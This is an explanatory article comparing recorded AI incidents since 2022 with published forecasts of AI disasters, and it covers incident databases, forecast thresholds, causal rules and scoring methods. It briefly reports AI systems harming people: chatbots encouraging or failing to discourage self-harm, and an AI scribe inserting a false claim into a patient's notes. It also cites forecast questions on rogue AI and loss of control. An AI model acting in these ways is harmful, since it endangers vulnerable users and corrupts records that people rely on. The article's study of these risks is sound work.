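# How the record of AI harms since 2022 compares with earlier forecasts of AI disasters

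## What is being compared, and how AI harms are recorded

An AI disaster forecast estimates how likely it is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will contribute to serious harm by some date, such as a deadly accident or a crippling cyberattack. Forecasters, researchers, governments and companies have published many such estimates since 2022. The more careful ones set a threshold for how large an event must be to count, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The forecasts can now be compared with four years of events, but this is difficult because nobody keeps an official list of harms involving AI, and people disagree about when a harm should be attributed to AI.

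People make these forecasts because they have to make decisions before there is enough evidence. A legislature writing a reporting law or an insurer pricing a policy has to assume some rate of bad failures, and most kinds of AI failure lack the long record of past cases that house fires have. People who fear the worst outcomes are particularly interested in *warning shots*, which are harmful AI events, short of catastrophe, that might alert people to larger dangers. Warning shots could give people a chance to change course, but only if small failures come before large ones and people interpret them correctly, and neither is certain.

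The comparison starts in 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. Forecasts from 2022 date from the last months before the release or the first weeks after it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharply expectations then changed. It covers the US securities filings of 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. At the end of 2022, 13% of the companies with a filing in force warned investors of any harm from AI. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. Over the same period, warnings about AI in cyberattacks and weapons spread from a single company to 45% of those with a filing in force. Only 6% of first-time warnings came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company, so companies were mostly reacting to what AI in general might do.

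### Incident, malfunction, misuse, near miss, cause

An *AI incident* is an event that implicates an AI system in actual or alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. In December 2018 an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. This counts as an AI incident, and Allmendinger and colleagues include it in their data, but few people who worry about AI disasters are thinking of accidents with warehouse machinery.

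An *AI malfunction* is an AI system behaving in a way its operators did not intend. A September 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, describes an Australian patient whose urologist used an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and writes the notes. The scribe added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. *Misuse* is a person using an AI system to do harm, and the system itself may work perfectly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finance employee who transferred $25 million in February 2024 after a video conference with colleagues who were all deepfakes, or synthetic likenesses of real people. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The paper cites a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in December 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug, but the child was unhurt.

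The hardest term is *but-for cause*, a factor without which the harm would not have happened. The deepfake fraud fits this definition fairly clearly, since without the fake colleagues there would have been no meeting to deceive anyone. A knife attack in Zürich in October 2024, which seriously injured three five-year-old boys, is harder to classify. According to the indictment, the attacker planned it in detail and used ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database lists the attack, correctly under its own rules, because an AI system had some role in it, but nothing in the entry shows that the attack would not have happened without the chatbot. A list of events that *implicate* AI will therefore always be longer than a list of events AI *caused* in this sense, and for deaths the difference can be very large.

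### Who keeps the record

Very little of the record comes from mandatory reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reporting laws in force in May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain systems to report serious incidents to authorities, but does not require the authorities to publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. These laws do not require public disclosure either. The paper found no such mandate anywhere else. The public record therefore consists overwhelmingly of news stories that people or software have sorted.

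People sort the reports at the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020 and is maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a report. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and Mengesha and colleagues count 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happen to have read. Editors then decide whether a report describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. In March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database had 5,499 reports grouped into 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. Editors separately record *issues*, which are harms that might happen, and *variants*, which are events that closely resemble an incident already on file. Because linking reports by hand is slow, *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software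 to suggest matches.

Classifying the harms by hand is even slower. Under a scheme devised by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two annotators work independently on each incident, followed by peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. Only 214 incidents had been classified this way by 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

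The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, records AI harms almost entirely with software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model removes events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and *hazards*, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and if most of an event's articles get a different label from the event, the event's label changes. Finally, the software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and uses a language model to determine whether to merge them. Because the OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred, a near miss that is an incident in the AI Incident Database will usually be a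 hazard at the OECD.

The third record, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to grade them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm. It is still unclear how far to trust the grades, but the tracker's makers have begun to test them. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human experts separately graded the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' joint grades at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the models, but the experts' low agreement casts some doubt on severity grading itself. Ten incidents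 is also a very small sample.

In mid-2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's collection. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports that the AI Incident Database has since reached 1,600. The best attempt at a single figure comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who merged both collections with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and counted 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They treated one harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits and investigations. When they could not tell whether two records matched, they kept both, so some duplicates surely remain. About two thirds of the 9,001 incidents came only from the OECD.

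A count of AI harms can depend heavily on which collection it draws from. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents in which a child came to harm or plausibly might have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

### What the yearly counts measure

Newspapers and policy papers most often repeat the figures from Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical survey, which reported 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) confirms the last two figures and adds that the yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022. The 149 comes from the previous year's edition, which Williams and Scurrell cite. Recorded incidents therefore rose 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

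Stanford takes its numbers from the AI Incident Database, so they cannot independently confirm the database's counts. Stanford HAI notes that the numbers for past years keep changing because contributors add old events late. In September 2026, for example, the database gained an entry about a Kansas police lieutenant who had tracked his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader. A local station had reported his arrest in October 2022.

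The OECD's monthly count also rose, peaking at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Part of the long-run trend may come from a change of method, since the OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been reprocessing its older entries since.

Incident counts cannot show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The clearest demonstration is a worked example from Mengesha and colleagues on chatbots and self-harm. They asked in how many conversations with US users seeking help over suicidal thoughts or self-harm a chatbot had encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. They then estimated the real number from usage data and OpenAI's published figures on its models' responses, and got about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million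 in 2025, a rise of two thirds. The total number of conversations in which users sought such help rose from roughly 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third. These are rough estimates that apply one company's data to a whole industry, and the team's own simulation gave only a 59% chance that use rose while harm per use fell.

Press attention also increases the counts. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME's Harry Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI (Booth 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). One event can also become several entries. The OECD's software attaches articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or long feature that appears months later is likely to be recorded as a new event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor on the same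 self-harm question, they got 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

Under-reporting has the opposite effect. For a harm to enter a database, someone must notice it, recognise that AI had a part in it, write it down and tell a reporter or contributor, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that the losses at each step multiply. Companies rarely report incidents themselves. They had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to company filings. Slow, diffuse harms to people without lawyers or English-language newspapers are the most easily missed, such as those caused by a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes.

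This bias matters less for testing disaster forecasts than it seems to, because someone would record an accident that killed a hundred people. However, the records could miss a large fraud or power cut if it was reported as an ordinary crime or fault and no one knew that an AI system was involved. Booth reports that even among the incidents recorded since 2023, more than a third involve an AI developer nobody could identify.

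The mix of reported incidents has changed as their number has grown. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the share of incidents that people caused on purpose grew every year from 2021 to 2025. In the merged collection of Allmendinger and colleagues, 43% of incidents are misuse and 13% are failures of the AI system itself. Much of the growth is fraud and fake imagery, which harm their victims but are very different from the mass-casualty accidents and attacks that most disaster forecasts describe.

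The severity grades support the same conclusion, with one exception. Of the 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker on 10 June 2026, 1,166 had a grade of 1 for direct financial harm and only ten had a 5 (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*). The exception is that the number of incidents with moderate or high grades in several types of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, while the total in Stanford's series grew by 56%. That could mean that the typical incident got worse, or that journalists wrote more fully about bad cases and so gave the model more harms to grade. Because human experts agree so loosely on the grades, it would be unwise to rely on the difference.

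None of these sources gives the share of recorded incidents that involves a death. The closest measure is a score that Giudici and colleagues calculate for each type of harm, which rises as more incidents are rated near the top of the severity scale. Direct physical harm scores 0.27, and the ten types range from 0.25 for environmental harm to 0.36 for malicious content. Most recorded incidents, then, involve little or no direct physical injury. One can only determine case by case how many people have died and whether they would have died without AI.

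## The main forecasts: their thresholds, dates and probabilities

Most general forecasts of AI disasters come from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold, and from surveys of invited experts. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities and the site combines them into one figure. On Manifold, users trade shares in outcomes with play money, and the price of a share serves as the outcome's probability. Whoever writes a question on either site also writes its *resolution criteria*, the rules for judging later whether the answer was yes or no.

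Two Metaculus questions cover events "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. The first has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, in 2021 dollars, and the second has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. On 17 November 2025, their probabilities were 80% and 40%, respectively. Both figures come from a list of related questions shown beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely…* (2023), a narrower question about AI cyberattacks that had already resolved no.

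The nearest equivalent on Manifold is *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?*, which has a separate probability for each year up to 2030. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems…* is a version of a question about harm within three days by the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Carlini (2024) published the original set of questions in *You should forecast the future of AI*, arguing that many people with confident opinions about AI's future would have been just as confident five years earlier, and wrong. Two other Manifold questions, *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* and *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, cover much larger losses, but very few people trade on either.

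The two big surveys are more recent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's answers from May and June 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on behalf of MIT and the University of Queensland.

| Threshold | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters | Date of reading | Causal rule |
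|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% | Metaculus users | 17 November 2025 | An AI system malfunctions; misuse and negligent supervision do not count |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% | Metaculus users | 17 November 2025 | Same |
| $1 billion, with each death counted as $10 million | End of 2026 / 2028 / 2030 | 25% / 54% / 71% | 71 traders on Manifold | 30 October 2025 | Direct result of an advanced AI's decisions, actions or output, and would not have happened without it |
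| 100 deaths or $100 million within three days | By 2027 | About 35% | 3 traders on Manifold | Undated | AI is the primary cause |
| 1 million deaths | By 2030 | 3% | 8 traders on Manifold | February 2026 | AI acts in a way its operators could not reasonably predict |
| 10 million deaths | Before 2040 | 18% | 9 traders on Manifold | April 2025 | AI is the main cause, through malice, recklessness or poor judgement |
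| 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Forecasting Research Institute panel | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | The event is "AI-driven" |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 | 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | The harm belongs to one of 24 categories of AI risk |

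Most of these questions set two thresholds, a number of deaths and a sum of money, and an event only has to cross one of them. The number of dollars per death varies widely. The smaller Metaculus question sets 100 deaths against $1 billion, or $10 million per death. The figure is $200 million for the larger Metaculus question, $2 billion for the Forecasting Research Institute's question, and about $100,000 for the MIT–Queensland survey. If the Institute's question resolves yes, it will probably be because of deaths, since accidents that kill 50 people are far more common than accidents that cost $100 billion. In the MIT–Queensland survey, the money threshold is much easier to cross than the death threshold.

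### The website forecasts

For the smaller disasters, Manifold traders gave 71% by the end of 2030 and Metaculus users gave 80% by the end of 2031. The thresholds differ slightly because Manifold adds deaths and damage together, counting each death as $10 million. An accident that killed 60 people and did $500 million of damage would count as $1.1 billion and pass on Manifold, but it would miss both the death and damage thresholds on Metaculus. The causal rules differ far more than the thresholds, so the two probabilities are similar partly by luck.

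Manifold's yearly forecasts also have the earliest deadlines in the table. In October 2025 traders put the probability of a qualifying incident at 8% by the end of that year and 25% by the end of 2026, which implies a 17% chance that the first one would happen in 2026. An earlier copy of the question, from July 2025, had higher probabilities for both years but the same 71% for 2030.

The three traders on Carlini's question put 64% on the lowest band, which ends at 100 deaths or $100 million, and about 15% on at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion. But the average Manifold calculated from the bands was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Almost all of that average comes from the 5% on the top band, which has no upper limit. With only three traders, that 5% may be one person's guess.

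Other thin markets have similar problems, and their forecasts are only a rough guide to what a few interested people believed. Early in 2025, Manifold traders gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people has also killed 1,000. On the question about rogue AI, the eight traders' probability rises from 3% by 2030 to 36% by 2050.

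The larger Metaculus question has a better pedigree, since other forecasters have used it as a reference point. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, noted it at 25% in October 2024 while making estimates of their own. Their combined probability for an AI calamity was 9.7%, with individual answers from 1% to 40%. One member wrote out the working for a million deaths. This forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives, and 20% if it does not:

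0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The calculation included wars fought with AI. Someone who left those out, or who thought superintelligence unlikely within ten years, could use the same method and get an estimate near the bottom of the group's range.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who are people who forecast accurately in past tournaments. In the ninth round, it asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

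It is unusual for superforecasters to give higher probabilities than experts. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Fifty deaths is not very extreme, though. A superforecaster who started from how often aircraft, trains and power grids fail, then imagined AI controlling more of them over 24 years, could easily reach 70%.

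The panel also forecast when the event would happen, supposing that it happens at all by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the two answers gives an implied probability for 2031:

- Experts: 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16%
- Superforecasters: 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175, or about 18%

The same calculation for 2035 gives 31% and 35%. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the individual products. Suppose three forecasters put the chance by 2050 at 20%, 60% and 90%, and the share of that chance falling by 2031 at 50%, 10% and 25%. The medians are 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two numbers gives 10%, 6% and 22.5%, with a median of 10%. The true figure for the panel could be a few points above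 or below 16% or 18%, and perhaps more.

Even so, the panel's forecast is far below Metaculus's 80%, which covers almost the same period. Part of the gap comes from the money threshold, which is a hundred times higher in the panel's question. If an AI system malfunctioned and cost businesses $5 billion without killing anyone, the Metaculus question would resolve yes and the panel's would stay open. Software failures can be very expensive without being deadly, so events like this may account for much of Metaculus's 80%. If both groups are right, at least 62 of the 80 points must come from malfunctions that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill fewer than 50 people, because a malfunction that kills 100 people also passes the panel's threshold.

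The questions also differ in which causes they count, but this mostly makes the gap harder to explain. Panel members most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, then from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, and then from transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Metaculus's malfunction rule excludes many of these causes, so the panel's broader question should normally get the higher probability.

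The larger Metaculus question is even harder to reconcile with the panel's forecast. Any event that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion is also big enough for the panel's question, but Metaculus users gave such an event a 40% chance before 2032, more than twice the panel's implied figure for a much smaller one. The forecasts could still be consistent if panel members took "AI-driven" to require a much tighter causal link than Metaculus users had in mind. Otherwise, the two groups disagree about how dangerous the next five years are. The panel's forecast probably deserves more weight because it is half a year newer and comes from people recruited in advance, whereas Metaculus users choose which questions to answer.

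The panel also estimated the chance of a far larger AI-related catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. They were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 1%, 5% and 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. By comparison, the experts thought a 50-death event more likely than not by 2050.

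### The MIT–Queensland survey

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that things carry on as usual and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

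Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical precautions, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained above 5%.

The 18 risks are not independent, since a single AI-assisted cyberattack could fall under several of them at once. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than that of the most likely one, about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers against inferring one. Manifold traders did give a single probability for a very similar threshold. Early in 2025, they put 32% on AI, including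 its misuse, causing a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030.

In the survey, an outcome could also count as catastrophic without killing anybody, such as a financial loss above $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across several countries, or something with no natural unit, like "authoritarian lock-in". The survey is therefore easy to misread as saying that 18 risks each have a 10% chance of killing a million people. Several of the risks are not events. For example, competition between AI developers, which ranked among the five most severe, doesn't happen on a particular date.

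Saeri and colleagues first set the survey's threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after pilot testing, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the level below it ending at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit anywhere on the scale. A steady loss of $20 billion a year could reach the new threshold within the five years without any single disaster, so the record of individual incidents is a poor test of this kind of forecast.

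Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several reasons for caution about the percentages. The experts have no established record of accurate forecasting, some of them volunteered for the study, and each rated only the risks in their own fields, which they may worry about more than other people do. Saeri and colleagues add that the results agree with forecasting websites to within an order of magnitude, and cite the larger Metaculus question. This is weak reassurance, since an order of magnitude either side of 10% runs from 1% to 100%. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for disasters that kill 800 million people.

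A commenter on *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the team's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how much the probabilities would change if the experts had rated the same dangers from all sources, with or without AI. If they would change little, AI may not have raised the risks, and may only have become associated with them because people now use it in nearly everything. The survey did not include this comparison, so its results cannot settle this but-for question.

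### What each question leaves out

The same event can count under one forecast but not another because their rules about causation differ. Misuse is the clearest case. The Metaculus questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, so a disaster that a person ordered an AI to cause does not count. The MIT–Queensland survey has a separate category for weapons and cyberattacks. The creator of the $1 billion question on Manifold would count a disaster if a person simply told an AI to cause one and the AI did the planning, but not if the AI had only helped with research. In the comments, the creator considered terrorists who build a bomb with ChatGPT. The answer would be yes if the chatbot invented a new and much more powerful kind of bomb, and no if the terrorists could have found the design in a manual. Applying this but-for test would require somebody to know what the terrorists could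 have done without the chatbot.

The Metaculus and Manifold questions have opposite rules on negligence. Metaculus excludes disasters that result from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI properly. When a trader on Manifold asked about people who neglected checks that their contract required, the question's creator called it "a clear YES". If a bank left an AI agent unattended for a weekend and it caused $2 billion of damage, the Manifold question would resolve yes and the Metaculus question would probably resolve no. Most large accidents involve some human lapse, so a strict judge on Metaculus might never find a qualifying event. That makes the 80% forecast there look high, though the forecasters may expect a lenient judge.

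Carlini's rule depends on whether a person approved the AI's work. If an AI designs a bridge that collapses and no human reviewed the design, the deaths count. If an engineer signed off on the design, the engineer is at fault. The creator of Manifold's $1 billion question took a similar view when a trader suggested that ChatGPT might have written the bug behind the CrowdStrike outage, a worldwide computer failure in July 2024. The creator would have hesitated to blame the AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code.

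*What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a draft of the smaller Metaculus question that asked about an event "precipitated by AI" and did not mention malfunction. One reader brought up MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX that contributed to crashes with more than 100 deaths. The reader did not think MCAS was AI, but imagined a similar system with a weak AI component that worked reasonably well inside a badly designed aircraft. The reader wanted the question to separate AI that fails unexpectedly from AI that people use badly. The published question roughly does this by adding "malfunction", but investigators of a real crash would often find both problems.

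AI can contribute to many deaths in war while working as its operators intend, and the malfunction questions exclude those deaths. Manifold's $1 billion question counts a strike by AI-led military hardware only if the operators did not intend it and would not have made it under manual control. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel named military systems among the most likely causes of a qualifying event. Anyone comparing that forecast with the record has to decide whether an intended strike on a target suggested by an AI system counts as "AI-driven".

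*Share-price falls* are simpler, since both Metaculus and Manifold exclude them from their $1 billion questions. The exclusion is essential because share prices can fall sharply without any AI malfunctioning. When the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with its AI model in January 2025, technology shares lost around $1 trillion in value, more than any minimum dollar threshold in the table, because investors had changed their minds about what other companies were worth. The Manifold question also excludes a market crash that an AI causes, if prices soon recover.

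The last category is *cumulative harm*, where many small losses add up to a large one. Carlini's question counts every death for which AI is primarily at fault, but only within three days, so self-driving cars would have to kill people at an extraordinary rate to affect the result. The 10-million-death question on Manifold would count deaths from the same glitch over several months. Another Manifold question, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covers 1,000 deaths blamed on an AI system by the end of 2035. Its creator has said that crashes by a fleet of self-driving cars would count even if the fleet were safer than human drivers, so the question could resolve yes because of a fleet that saved thousands of lives overall.

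Manifold's $1 billion question is about a single event, and under its rules damage from separate incidents can't be added together. But the creator's list of qualifying examples includes a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves. Those deaths would almost certainly happen one at a time, so the creator would have to decide whether they counted as a single incident.

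## How to score a forecast of a rare disaster

The usual way to judge a forecast after its deadline is with a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of p. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between p and the outcome, so it is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and lower is better. The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Zero is perfect here too, but all other scores are negative, so higher is better.

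Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe. Simpler rules often lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards forecasters whatever probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster who honestly gives a fair die a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72, but answering 5% would raise the average to 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer averages −0.45 and the 5% answer does worse, at −0.54. With the simpler rule, forecasters would get their best average score on any unlikely disaster by saying that it will never happen.

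### Why one "no" says so little

The narrower Metaculus question from dschwarz and will_aldred is a good test case, because its deadline has passed. It opened in May 2023 and asked whether an AI cyberattack would cause an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. The 84 forecasters ended at 0.5%, and the question resolved no. These are the scores for that forecast and three others that somebody might have made:

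| Forecast | Brier score if no | Brier score if yes | Log score if no | Log score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Minus infinity |
| 0.5% | 0.000025 | 0.990 | −0.005 | −5.30 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | −0.051 | −3.00 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.223 | −1.61 |

The 0.5% forecast got an almost perfect score, but someone who knew nothing about AI and assumed that disasters never happen would have scored even better. A forecaster who said 5% thought a disaster was ten times as likely, but still gave a 95% chance that none would happen. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much an outcome favours one forecast over another. It is the probability that the first forecaster gave to the outcome divided by the probability that the second gave to it, which here is 0.995 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now favour the first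 by about 51 to 49.

The two scoring rules also treat very small probabilities differently. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score is too lenient towards people who say an event is impossible when it is only unlikely. If the true chance of a disaster is 10%, a forecast of 0% will get a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 25%, because it is 10 percentage points from the true chance instead of 15. Under the log score, the 0% forecaster would receive an infinite penalty if a single disaster happened. Metaculus uses log scores partly because one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences. It keeps the penalties finite by preventing users from forecasting below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

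### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. One question isn't enough to judge calibration, and judging it for rare events takes a great many. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 unrelated questions with 0.5% each time. If that is exactly right, there is a 61% chance that none of the events happens (0.995¹⁰⁰). If the true chance is twice as high, at 1%, there is a 37% chance that none happens. Seeing none of the 100 events happen would therefore favour 0.5% over 1% by only 1.7 to 1.

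Earthquake researchers have the same problem with far more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary forecasts for 10,000 cases. One gave each case a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other gave a third of that, so the first implied about ten earthquakes and the second about three. When the first forecast was exactly right, only 21% of comparisons using the Brier score showed with statistical confidence that it was better, as did 30% of those using the log score.

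Questions with less extreme probabilities are more informative, but it still takes many of them to judge a forecaster. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 distinct questions to tell consistent accuracy from luck. Even that may be too few. In a simulation by a Metaculus employee, *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, one forecaster knew the true probabilities and another missed them by 6.5 percentage points on average. The worse forecaster won about 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

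There are far fewer than 100 questions about AI disasters, and they overlap heavily. Any malfunction that kills 1,000 people would resolve both Metaculus questions about malfunctions, so they are closer to one test than two. Scores on AI disasters alone therefore can't show who is good at forecasting them, and probably won't for many years. A forecaster's record on other subjects is some guide if skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to a technology that changes this quickly.

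### Forecasts that have not reached their deadline

Most of the disaster forecasts can't be scored yet. A question about whether something will happen before 2032 can resolve yes on any day, but it can only resolve no at the end. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that this makes good forecasts look too low if people score only questions already resolved. In 2008, for example, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck an area that the Survey had given a less than 10% chance of one above magnitude 6.7. The forecast looks wrong there, and the many places that have had no large earthquake can't count in its favour until 2038.

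The effect is visible even when early resolutions are rare. Lehmann collected 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions in August 2024 and found only 35 with deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 raised the rate at which events happened, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points. Nearly all AI disaster questions are of this type, so the distortion could be much larger for them. For example, the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about a 16% chance that an AI-driven accident would kill 50 people by the end of 2031. If one did so in 2027, many commentators would say the panel had been too complacent, even though about one in six events given that probability should happen if forecasts are accurate.

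Lehmann's simplest remedy is to wait for the deadline. People who can't wait can assume a pattern for the risk over time, such as the same risk every year, and work out what the forecast implied for the period so far.

### What a quiet year does to an 80% forecast

The smaller Metaculus malfunction question stood at 80% on 17 November 2025, and its deadline is the end of 2031, 6.12 years later. To judge it on 5 December 2026, one needs the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of getting through t years without an event is e^(−rate × t). The forecast implies a 20% chance of getting through all 6.12 years, which fixes the rate:

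- Hazard rate: −ln(0.20) / 6.12 = 0.263 a year
- Chance of no qualifying event in the first 1.05 years: e^(−0.263 × 1.05) = 76%
- Chance of an event in the 5.07 years left, if none has happened: 1 − e^(−0.263 × 5.07) = 74%

So somebody who believed the 80% forecast should have thought it quite likely that nothing would happen by now. If nothing did, the forecast should fall, but only by about six points. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a rational forecast of whether something will happen by a fixed date always falls as time passes without the event or any other news. A forecaster who still said 80% in December 2026 would have become more worried, because reaching the same probability in less time requires a higher hazard rate, 0.32 a year.

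People find this confusing because the near-term risk can rise while the total risk falls. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. Similarly, after a quiet 2026, a forecaster could reasonably lower their estimate of the chance of a disaster by 2031 and still be more worried about 2027 than they had been about 2026.

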